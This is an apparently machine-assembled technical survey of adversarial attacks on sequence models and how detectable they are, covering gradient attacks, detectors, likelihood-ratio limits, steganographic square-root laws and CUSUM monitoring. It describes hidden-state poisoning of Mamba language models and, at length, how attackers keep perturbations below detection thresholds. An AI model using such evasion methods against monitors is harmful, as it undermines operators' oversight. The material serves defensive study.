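# What makes adversarial attacks on sequence models detectable

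## Sequence models, perturbations and detectors

An adversarial attack deliberately alters a model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. A sequence model takes an ordered series as input, such as speech, sensor readings, text or the observations of a software agent. A small alteration is often enough to change the model's output. A detector is a test that labels each input as attacked or clean.

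The FordA dataset holds recordings of engine noise, each a series of 500 measurements with a label for whether a certain symptom exists in a part of the car. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, trained a neural network to predict the label. When they moved each reading up or down by 0.1, in whichever direction increased the network's error, its accuracy fell by 57.9%. When they made the change in many small steps, keeping every reading within 0.1 of its original value, accuracy fell by 70.2%. Someone could use these attacks to hide an engine fault. Across 85 datasets, the two attacks cut accuracy by an average of 43.2% and 56.9%, respectively.

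The network is the target model, whose output the attacker wants to change. The perturbation is all the nudges taken together. Its size depends on the measure used, which here is the largest change to any reading. The attacker's budget is the limit on that size, here 0.1. The perturbation's temporal structure is how it is arranged along the series, including where it starts, how long it lasts, and how smooth or concentrated it is. The engine perturbation runs from the first reading to the last and can jump from +0.1 to −0.1 between neighbouring readings.

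### How a change at one step reaches another

The engine network is convolutional. It slides short filters along the trace and averages the results over time, so a perturbation affects the output through the filters that cover it. Other sequence models carry information forward from step to step, which matters when an attacker can change only part of the input.

A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the old state and the new input. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) explains that the network's predictions depend on the past only through this running summary. Altering one input therefore changes the state, and the changed state feeds into every later update, even if all the later inputs are genuine.

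A transformer keeps the whole sequence. Its attention layers store two vectors for every step i, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and compute the output at step t as a weighted average of the stored values:

yₜ = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ),

where both sums run over the steps up to t and qₜ is a query vector computed from the current step. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, call this an eidetic memory, because it retains every token (a word or piece of a word) exactly. A change to the third input changes k₃ and v₃. Since the weights sum to one, extra weight on step 3 also takes weight from all the others. Nothing in the formula itself weakens the effect with distance, so the third input can matter as much at step 3,000 as at step 4.

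State-space models return to a summary of fixed size. In the notation of Chattopadhyay and colleagues the state follows

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Aₜ + vₜBₜ,

where Aₜ controls how much of the old state survives and Bₜ how the new input enters. If Aₜ multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, a change shrinks to about 12% of itself after 20 steps. If it multiplies by 1.05, the change grows to about 2.7 times its first size. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, derived this behaviour for a simplified, linear version of a state-space forecaster. With a transition of the growing kind, their bound on the error that an attacker can cause rises exponentially with the length of the input.

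In Mamba, a widely used state-space language model, Aₜ depends on the current input, so each token also affects how much earlier information the model keeps. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) exploited this by inserting short phrases between a passage and questions about it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba's score fell from 0.242 to as little as 0.017, while SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, never dropped below 0.98. SmolLM3 had extra training in following instructions and Mamba had none, which weakens the comparison. Pythia, the transformer that matches Mamba in size and training data, scored close to guessing even without the phrases, so it cannot serve as a control. The drop in Mamba's own score is therefore firmer evidence than its contrast with SmolLM3.

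### Measuring and making a perturbation

If x = (x₁, …, x_T) is the original series and δ the perturbation, the attacked input is x′ = x + δ. Three measures of size are usual:

- the largest value, ‖δ‖∞ = maxₜ |δₜ|;
- the total energy, ‖δ‖₂² = Σₜ δₜ²;
- the number of steps changed, ‖δ‖₀.

Nobody can add 0.1 to a word, so for text the count of words or tokens changed usually does the work.

Perturbations with the same energy can differ greatly in their largest change and in how many readings they alter. Changing each of 500 engine readings by 0.1 gives a largest change of 0.1 and an energy of 500 × 0.01 = 5. A single spike of about 2.24 has the same energy but alters one reading, and its largest change is more than twenty times as great. A limit on the largest change also allows more total energy in a longer series. In an electricity demand dataset with 24 readings per series, changes of 0.1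 give a total energy of 0.24, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that both their attacks needed changes of 0.3 or more on this dataset.

In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) used a sparse attack that altered fewer than 10% of the time steps in household electricity data and raised a forecasting model's error up to 2.42-fold. They computed the error only over the attacked steps, so the rise over the whole series was smaller.

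A budget of this kind is a proxy for the idea that the alteration should leave the true answer unchanged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls such budgets a highly limited picture of real threats, but defends them because they are well defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. Anand and Pappas instead define the attacker's limit by the detector, allowing any signal that does not raise the alarm rate.

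Most attacks find δ with the gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error), which gives the direction to change each reading to increase the loss and the rate at which the loss would rise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-size step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)), where f is the target model, L the loss, y the label and ε the budget. The iterated form, called iFGSM or BIM, takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips any reading that has moved more than ε from its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes this to any measure of the perturbation's size by moving the input back to the nearest point within the budget after each step. When the budget limits the largest change to any reading, this projection is the same as clipping.

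Iterating an attack usually changes more predictions. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) ran FGSM and iFGSM against three kinds of network on three datasets, and iFGSM changed more predictions in eight of the nine combinations. Where the gap was widest, FGSM changed 6.4% of predictions and iFGSM changed 98.9%. However, the name iFGSM does not always refer to the same attack. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) defines it without the clipping, so 40 steps of 0.03 can move a reading by as much as 1.2.

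### What a detector measures

The simplest detectors use only the input. One in Anand and Pappas is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a series to two numbers and then reconstructs it. A series that it reconstructs badly is suspect. Another detector uses the residual, the difference between the forecaster's prediction and the value that then arrived. Sokerin and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate clean series from attacked ones. They started with strong attacks and weakened them by a fifth at a time so that the classifier also learned to detect small perturbations.

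Other detectors use a model's internal state as it processes the input. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) ran résumés through Mamba and classified each token from its activations in Mamba's layers. The paper reports F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. When the planted phrases differed in structure from those in training, F1 fell from 99.3% to 91.6% for whole documents and from 95.9% to 79.2% for single tokens.

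The output probabilities are a third source of evidence, and using them takes little extra computation because the model already produces them. A speech recogniser assigns a probability to every possible token at each time step. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) summarise these probabilities by their largest, smallest and median values and by their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. They also compute the KL divergence between the distributions at consecutive time steps, which measures how much the two differ.

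Finally, a detector can alter the input, for example by rounding the readings, smoothing them or cutting off part of the series, and compare the new output with the original. The method relies on the tendency of such harmless changes to alter the model's output when the input is adversarial. *AEGIS* (2026) describes this instability as the basis of a growing body of work. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) notes that an attacker can train the perturbation to keep working after the input is altered.

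### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors reduce their evidence to a single suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Suppose a test of one such detector gave the following invented results.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked inputs | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but cannot increase either. In this test one alarm in four is false, but attacks are usually rarer in practice. With 20 attacked inputs and 10,000 clean ones, the same detector would raise about 15 true alarms and 500 false ones.

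The false-positive rate depends only on clean inputs, so a defender can set the threshold without having seen an attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), working with images in *Learning to Verify*, set the threshold at the score that 95% of clean images fall below, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. That rate would be far too high for many running systems. Anand and Pappas set their autoencoder to give four or five false alarms a month on hourly data, or roughly 0.6% of hours.

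The AUC (area under the curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attacked input gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the detector of Vashagh and Razavi-Far had an AUC of 0.65, which is better than guessing. But at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, while raising alarms at random on 5% of inputs would have caught about 5%.

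### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the full workings of the target model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this access and commonly either queries the model or builds the perturbation on a substitute model, hoping that it transfers. SimBA, a query-based attack that Sokerin and colleagues adapted to time series, raises or lowers the reading at a random time point and keeps the change if the model's probability for the right answer falls. Perturbations built on a substitute often do transfer. Those that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed on one network cut the accuracy of a second, differently built network by 38.2% and 42.8%. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) relies on the same transfer to mislead classifiers that infer people's activities from Wi-Fi signals,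 so the attacker may be someone protecting their own privacy.

An attacker's knowledge of the detector is separate from their knowledge of the target model. A non-adaptive attacker builds the perturbation without considering any detector, even if they know the target model fully. An adaptive attacker tries both to change the model's output and to evade a known detector, for instance by adding the detector's score to the loss that the gradient steps increase. The hardest attacker to defend against is the adaptive white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of both the target model and the detector.

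Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the detector works, though few real attackers start with the defender's code. They justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should not count on keeping the method secret. They regard tests against non-adaptive attacks alone as "of very limited utility". An adaptive attacker can always use the non-adaptive attack, so a detection rate measured on non-adaptive attacks is only an upper bound on the rate against adaptive ones.

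The first remaining question is what makes an attack visible. The 500 small nudges and the single spike have equal energy, but a detector that checks only for extreme readings would catch the spike and miss the nudges. Size alone does not determine whether an attack is detectable, even by the likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible detector when both the clean and the attacked distributions are known. Experience with images does not carry over directly either. Sokerin and colleagues point out that standard attacks which are invisible in a photograph leave artefacts that stand out in a plotted time series. The second question is how to test a claim of detection when the next attacker may have read the paper that makes it.

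## Theory of how size, length and shape limit detection

A detector receives one complete recording of n steps and must label it clean or attacked. Clean recordings follow a probability distribution P₀, and attacked recordings follow a distribution P₁. The more the two distributions overlap, the less accurate the best possible detector is. The size of a perturbation therefore matters only relative to the ordinary variation in the data. A shift of 0.1 is easy to detect in a signal that normally varies by 0.001 but hard to detect in one that varies by 10.

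### The best possible detector

The likelihood ratio P₁(x)/P₀(x) compares how probable a recording x is under attack with how probable it is without one. The likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman-Pearson theorem, no other detector with the same false-positive rate has a higher detection rate. The test also has the highest possible AUC, as *Approximating the Hotelling Observer with Autoencoder-Learned Efficient Channels* (2020) notes. If the steps are independent, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step, so evidence accumulates with each step. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) assume a defender who uses this test and design attacks on software agents to pass it.

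Let α be the false-positive rate and β the share of attacks that the detector misses. For the best test,

α + β = 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if P₀ and P₁ are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. It is awkward to compute for long sequences. Theorists usually work instead with the KL divergence, D = E₀[ln(P₀(x)/P₁(x))], where E₀ is the average over clean recordings. For independent steps, D is simply the sum of the divergences at each step. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(D/2), to conclude that α + β is at least 1 − √(D/2). Franzmeyer and colleagues give another bound, which is tighter when false alarms must be rare:

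α ln(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) ln((1−α)/β) ≤ D.

If D = 0.02 and the false-positive rate is 1%, Pinsker's inequality allows a detection rate of at most 11%, and the second bound allows about 4.4%. These limits hold for every possible detector.

When D is zero, α + β = 1, so the detection rate equals the false-positive rate and no detector does better than raising alarms at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues give α = β = ½ for this case, which is one point on the line α + β = 1.

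P₀ and P₁ have to describe what the detector receives, which may be less than the full recording. An event camera produces a stream of timestamped events, and many systems first count the events in fixed time windows. Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, moved events to other times within the same window. This left every count unchanged, so a detector that reads only the counts can do no better than guess. Yet moving up to 10% of the events changed 81.6% of the correct predictions of a gesture-recognition network that used finer timing. The same attacks became visible in shorter windows and in windows that started at a different time. When Dipu and colleagues required the counts to stay the same in further sets of windows, the attack's success rate fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then to 37.2%.

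### A known perturbation in Gaussian noise

In one case the best detector has a simple formula. Let clean recordings be Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of readings varies together. (A detector that knows a non-zero mean can subtract it first.) The attacker adds a fixed perturbation δ, which the detector knows. Attacked recordings then have mean δ and the same covariance. In the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the terms that are quadratic in x cancel, leaving

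ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x)) = δᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

Only the first term depends on the recording. The best detector therefore computes the score δᵀΣ⁻¹x, a weighted sum of the readings, and compares it with a threshold. On clean recordings the score has mean 0 and variance δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. On attacked ones it has mean δᵀΣ⁻¹δ and the same variance. The distance between the two means, counted in standard deviations, is called d′, and

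d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

*A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) gives the same weights and quantity for radar, where δ is the signature of a possible target.

Both measures of performance follow from d′. In units of the standard deviation, the score of a random attacked recording minus that of a random clean one is normal with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. It is positive with probability

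AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) uses the same relation to rank features for detecting a signal. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 2.33).

The KL divergence in this case is d′²/2.

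| d′ | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

At d′ = 2 the AUC is 0.92, but the detector misses almost two attacks in three.

If the noise is independent from step to step and has unit variance, Σ is the identity matrix and d′² is the energy of the perturbation. The 500 engine nudges of 0.1 and the single spike of 2.24 are then equally detectable. Both have d′ ≈ 2.24, and the best detector for each catches about 46% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector for the nudges adds up 500 readings with the appropriate signs, while the detector for the spike checks a single reading.

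### What a longer recording changes

Now let the attacker raise every reading by the same amount c. In independent noise with unit variance, the energy is nc², so

d′ = c√n.

With c = 0.1, a recording of 100 steps gives d′ = 1 and an AUC of about 0.76, while one of 1,000 steps gives d′ ≈ 3.2 and an AUC of about 0.99. The detection rate at 1% false positives rises from 9% to 80%. The shift is a tenth of the noise, too small to pick out at any single step, but the sum of the shifts grows in proportion to n, while the random variation of the summed noise grows only as √n. To stay equally hidden, the attacker has to shrink the shift in proportion to 1/√n, from 0.1 at 100 steps to 0.01 at 10,000.

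Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary file, has a similar rule. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states it as a square-root law. In its simplest model, an image consists of n independent random bits, and the hidden message affects about m of them at random places, changing how often they equal 1. If m grows faster than √n, some detector's error rate approaches zero. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector eventually does little better than guessing. An image with 100 times as many pixels can therefore hide a message only ten times as long. When m grows faster than √n, counting the ones is enough to detect the message, because the message changes the count by an amount proportional to m, while chance changes it by an amount proportional to √n. When m grows more slowly, detection fails because the KL divergence between images with and without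 a message shrinks to zero. It is proportional to (m/n)² per bit, or m²/n in total.

Bash and colleagues proved a square-root law for covert communication, in which a sender transmits through Gaussian noise while a warden listens for any transmission. The number of bits the sender can transmit unnoticed over n steps grows as √n. The sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and the warden knows how they generated it but not what it contains. In one construction, each transmitted value is +a or −a with equal probability, so the warden's average reading stays at zero and only the power rises slightly. With unit-variance noise, the KL divergence per step is then about a⁴/4, compared with c²/2 for a known constant shift of size c. The amplitude a can therefore shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4). If the recording becomes 10,000 times as long, the sender has to make the amplitude ten times smaller,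 whereas a known constant shift would have to become 100 times smaller.

Both laws depend on what each side knows. In the covert-communication result, the sender must know a lower bound on the warden's noise power. In Ker's model, the detector knows the distribution of clean images exactly and the hider does not. A hider who did know it could imitate it perfectly, and the safe message length would then grow in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cites models of this kind as a reason not to treat the square-root law as universal. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, think perfect imitation is unlikely for anything as complex as digital media, and they extend the law to data in which each element depends on the one before. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) finds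 a similar law for detectors whose knowledge of clean data is imperfect.

Experiments support the law as a rule about averages. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, tested it on two large sets of images with newer hiding methods and a trained detector. The law held, although √N·log N, where N is the number of pixels, seemed to describe the safe message length more precisely. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) attributes the logarithm to the receiver's noiseless copy of the file. The rule is a poor guide for individual images. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) calls it "not usable as it is" because a uniform image hides a message much less securely than a textured one of the same size.

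The laws apply only partly to adversarial attacks. They limit how much information someone can hide, but an attacker wants to change a model's output, and the size of perturbation this takes depends on the model. If the model averages its readings, adding a constant c to each one moves the output by c at any length. The attacker therefore can't use a smaller shift on a longer recording, and the extra length helps the detector. If the model sums its n readings, the same shift moves the output by nc, so the attacker can produce a fixed change in the output with a shift proportional to 1/n. This shrinks faster than the 1/√n needed to stay equally hidden, so a longer recording helps the attacker.

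### Why shape matters in correlated noise

Neighbouring readings from a physical sensor usually resemble each other. Suppose that each reading has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the reading before it:

xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where the eₜ are independent and have variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A defender who knows this can predict each reading as 0.9 times the last one and examine the residual, rₜ = xₜ − 0.9xₜ₋₁. On clean data the residuals are independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Working with them loses nothing, since the first reading and the residuals together are enough to reconstruct the recording.

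Compare two perturbations of 100 steps, each of which changes every reading by exactly 0.1. The first always raises the reading. It moves each residual by c(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, because the prediction rises almost as much as the reading does. The second alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. When the reading goes up the prediction goes down, so the residual moves by c(1 + 0.9) = 0.19. Adding up the evidence from the first reading and the 99 residuals gives

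d′² = c² + 99c²(1 ∓ 0.9)²/0.19,

with the minus sign for the constant shift and the plus sign for the alternating one. The table adds a single spike of height 1 in the middle of the recording, which has the same energy as the other two.

| Perturbation | d′ in independent noise | Detection rate | d′ in correlated noise | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift of 0.1 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.25 | 2% |
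| Single spike of 1 | 1.0 | 9% | 3.1 | 78% |
| Alternating shift of 0.1 | 1.0 | 9% | 4.3 | 98% |

All detection rates are for a false-positive rate of 1%. The constant and alternating shifts have the same largest change, the same energy and the same number of altered readings, so none of the three usual measures of size distinguishes them. The noise often drifts up or down for many steps at a time but almost never zigzags, so a constant shift looks ordinary and an alternating shift is easier to detect.

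Smooth perturbations are not always harder to detect. With a correlation of −0.9, the noise zigzags, and the constant and alternating shifts exchange their values of d′. In *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019) studied a constant shift that lasts for part of a long recording. They found that the smallest detectable height depends on the noise only through its power at frequency zero, which is the sum of the covariances at all time lags. For noise with unit variance and correlation ρ between neighbours, that height is proportional to √((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)). This factor is 2.38 at ρ = 0.7 and 0.42 at ρ = −0.7, so a bump of the same length must be 5.7 times as high to be detected in the positively correlated noise.

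Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2023), in *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels*, proved that correlation in the noise does not change the square-root law, including its constant. The sender can reshape any signal designed for independent noise to match the correlated noise, which leaves the KL divergence unchanged. The receiver in their setting can undo the reshaping, but the target model in an adversarial attack will not, and a perturbation that blends into the noise may have little effect on the output. Experiments with smoothed attacks measure how much effect the attacker loses.

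### When the detector knows less

The formula for d′ assumes that the detector knows the exact shape of the perturbation, which a real defender rarely does. For the constant shift of 0.1 over 1,000 steps in independent unit noise, the best detector catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. If the defender knows only that the shape is one of 1,000 unrelated candidates of equal energy, testing them all gives 1,000 chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1%, each test can have a rate of only about 1 in 100,000. This raises the threshold to 4.26 standard deviations and lowers the detection rate to about 14%.

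If the attacker instead picks the sign of each 0.1 change at random and keeps the signs secret, the expression from Bash and colleagues gives a total KL divergence of 1,000 × 0.1⁴/4 = 0.025. No detector can catch more than about 5% of these attacks, and one that measures only the power of the recording catches about 2%. Not knowing when a perturbation starts also makes detection harder, but to a lesser degree.

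Most gradient attacks fall between the case of a known shape and the case of secret signs. Their signs look irregular, but they come from the target model's gradient, and a defender who has the model can compute gradients too. The perturbation also depends on the recording it alters, so P₁ is not a shifted copy of P₀ and the simple formula holds only approximately.

A defender must usually estimate the noise as well. According to Besson, a detector that estimates Σ from K clean recordings of n steps keeps, on average, a fraction (K − n + 2)/(K + 1) of the ideal d′². For recordings of 100 steps, it takes 197 clean recordings to keep half. Losing the other half would reduce the detection rate for the alternating shift from 98% to about 77%. A defender who knows something about the structure of the noise needs fewer recordings. In the example, a defender who knows the form of the equation has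 only one correlation and one variance to estimate. Detection gets worse if the training recordings already contain the perturbation, because the detector then treats part of the attack as noise.

Real data are also not exactly Gaussian, so a Gaussian approximation can overstate or understate how detectable an attack is. Bouette and colleagues found that when the noise is independent and follows a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does, the sender can hide √2 times as much information at the same KL divergence. But if a sensor reports only multiples of 0.1, a single reading of 20.37 reveals the attack, however small the perturbation is relative to the noise. No detector can outperform the likelihood-ratio test for the true distributions, but one that uses a regularity missing from the Gaussian approximation can outperform the d′ computed from it.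 Ker warns that statistical models of real images are very inaccurate.

In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026) applied a Gaussian KL detector to data from two water-system testbeds. They fitted a linear model to normal operation, computed the KL divergence between the last 60 residuals and the normal ones, and set the threshold for 1% false alarms. The detector caught 77% of the attacked data on the first testbed and 51% on the second. They attribute the lower share to three attacks smaller than one standard deviation of the noise, and they regard this as a basic limit for any detector trained without examples of attacks. The residuals on the second testbed were also slightly non-Gaussian, which they think raised the share of alarms that were false.

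A steady shift of half a standard deviation in 60 independent residuals gives d′ ≈ 3.9, and a detector that knew the shift's shape would catch about 94% of such attacks, so small amplitude alone does not explain the misses. The paper's detector must allow for any change in the mean or covariance and estimate both from the same 60 steps.

Learned detectors are also limited because they must approximate the likelihood ratio from examples. In the simulations of *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), an attacker slowly added a bias to a noisy linear system. Detectors designed to maximise the KL divergence eventually caught the attack almost every time, while one based on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, caught it much less often. The comparison favours the designed detectors because they had a correct model of the system and of how the bias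 enters it. One of them still improved on the basic design when the bias grew at a different rate than it was designed for.

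## Attacks on running systems that begin at an unknown time

A detector monitoring a pumping station or a software agent receives readings one at a time. An attack can begin at any step, and the defender needs an alarm while there is still time to act. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Readings follow the clean distribution P₀ up to some unknown step and the attacked distribution P₁ from then on. After each reading, the detector either raises an alarm or waits for the next one.

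The detection rate is of little use here, because a detector that runs long enough will eventually raise an alarm whether or not anyone attacks. The measures used instead are T, the mean number of steps before a false alarm on clean data, and the delay, the mean number of steps between the start of an attack and the alarm. A higher threshold increases both.

### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence over time but never lets the total fall below zero:

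Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + ln(P₁(xₖ)/P₀(xₖ))), starting from S₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when Sₖ reaches a threshold h. Suppose clean readings are independent with mean 0 and unit variance, and the attack adds c to each one. The logarithm is then cxₖ − c²/2. It averages −c²/2 on clean readings and +c²/2 on attacked ones, so the sum stays near zero until the attack starts and then climbs.

With c = 1, each reading contributes xₖ − 0.5. Five invented readings and a threshold of 2.5 show the rule at work.

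| Step | Reading | Evidence | CUSUM | Sum without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at step 5, while the ordinary sum is still far below the threshold. After a year of clean readings, the ordinary sum would be very negative, and an attack would have to offset all of that before the sum could reach the threshold.

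If the detector has the right P₁, no other rule with the same T has a shorter worst-case delay. For large T that delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(T)/I,

where I, the information rate, is the KL divergence of P₁ from P₀ for a single step. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, trace these two results to Moustakides and Lorden. The formula has a simple explanation. Under attack the sum climbs by I per step on average, and the threshold needed for a given T grows only as ln(T).

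For a shift of c in unit noise, I = c²/2. With T = 10,000, the formula gives a delay of about 18 steps at c = 1 and about 1,840 at c = 0.1. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3/I steps, which is about 5 at c = 1 and 460 at c = 0.1.

The approximation assumes that the attack stays fixed while T grows, and it overstates the delay for small shifts. Two older formulas do better:

T ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/I and delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1)/I.

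Ramtin and colleagues proved that they become exact as T grows and the shift shrinks towards zero. The table uses them for T = 10,000 and a detector tuned to the correct c.

| Shift c | ln(T)/I | Delay from the better formulas | c × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 605 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 20,500 | 2,550 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 5,640 | 56 |

In the last row, the simple formula gives a delay 18 times as long as T. That can't be right, because false alarms alone would stop the detector after 10,000 steps on average.

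### An attacker who knows the false-alarm limit

An attacker who knows T, the time between false alarms, can choose the shift accordingly. Ramtin and colleagues call an attack covert if its detection delay grows in proportion to T instead of ln(T), so the alarm comes hardly sooner than a false alarm would have. For a shift in the mean, this requires c to shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. This is the square-root law again, with T in place of the length of the recording. An attacker who changes only the variance can let the added amplitude shrink as slowly as T^(−1/4), the same exponent as in covert communication. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) treats a signal that the detector observes continuously, for which exact formulas were already available.

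Whether a covert attack is worth making depends on how harm accumulates. The last column of the table assumes that each step does harm in proportion to the shift c and that the harm adds up. Under that assumption, a shift of about 0.03 does the most harm before the alarm, five times as much as a shift of 1. If T were a hundred times larger, the most harmful attack would do ten times as much harm. But if harm grows with the square of the shift, a shift of 1 does more harm than any of the smaller shifts.

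### Why a cap on amplitude does not hide an attack

The calculation so far treats the readings as independent, but in a controlled process each action affects the next state, and the controller then reacts to that state. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) studies an attacker who sits between the controller and the process and replaces the controller's actions. The controller observes the resulting states but not the replacement actions.

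Earlier work tried to keep such attacks stealthy by limiting how much the replacement action could differ from the original. Russo and Proutiere argue that this fails because the chance of detection depends on the victim's detector, and because such a limit ignores the dynamics of the process. For example, if a warehouse orders stock every day and demand varies by dozens of items, an order that is three items short leaves a stock level that demand alone would often produce. But a single missing item would reveal the attack if demand never varied. A distance limit makes sense mainly when the victim can compare the altered signal with a reference copy, and even then the attacker may not know how the victim measures distance.

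Their alternative is to limit the information rate. For each state s and intended action a, let P(s, a) be the normal distribution of the next state and P′(s, a) the distribution under attack. The information rate is

I = E[KL(P′(s, a), P(s, a))],

averaged over the states that occur under attack and the actions that the controller intends there. An attack is ε-stealthy if I ≤ ε. By Lorden's bound, every detector then needs at least about ln(T)/ε steps when T is large. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 920 steps.

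Minimising I directly is difficult, so Russo and Proutiere minimise an upper bound on it using a linear program. A second program finds the least detectable attack that reduces the victim's long-run reward to a chosen level. A defender could use this second program to compare how detectable a damaging attack on each control policy would have to be.

The best attacks are generally random. An attacker who randomly switches between substitute actions produces a mixture of next-state distributions, which can be closer to the unattacked system's distribution than any of its components is. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Russo and Proutiere proved that the best Gaussian attack balances damage and stealth better than the best deterministic one. They also found that an attack cannot stay stealthy if it makes the controlled system unstable.

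In simulations of an inventory, a CUSUM detector took roughly three times as long to detect a random attack with a limited information rate as it took to detect an attack with capped amplitude. The limits were set so that both attacks reduced the victim's performance by a similar amount. Capping amplitude is the usual way to keep an attack hidden, so the comparison shows how much stealth an attacker gains in this one system by limiting the information rate instead. The detector had the exact probabilities for each attack, which a real defender would lack. The attacker had to avoid actions that could lead to states impossible under the intended action, because a single such state would prove the attack.

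### Staying below a known threshold

CUSUM in its original form requires P₁, but the attacker chooses P₁. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, therefore used a version that needs only the residual r of a linear model:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b), with an alarm when S exceeds τ.

They set b slightly above the average size of a clean residual, so that S tends to fall back to zero in normal operation. They then assumed an adaptive attacker who knows the model, the control commands, b and τ. This attacker can replace a sensor's reading with any value in its normal range, and so can set the residual exactly.

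If the attacker holds |r| at a constant value a above b, S rises by a − b per step. After n steps it equals n(a − b), so the detector stays silent if

a ≤ b + τ/n.

With b = 1 and τ = 10, the attacker can keep the residual at 2 for 10 steps, 1.1 for 100 steps or 1.01 for 1,000 steps. The detector limits how far the attacker can move a reading, but a residual of exactly 1 never causes an alarm, so the attacker can maintain it indefinitely.

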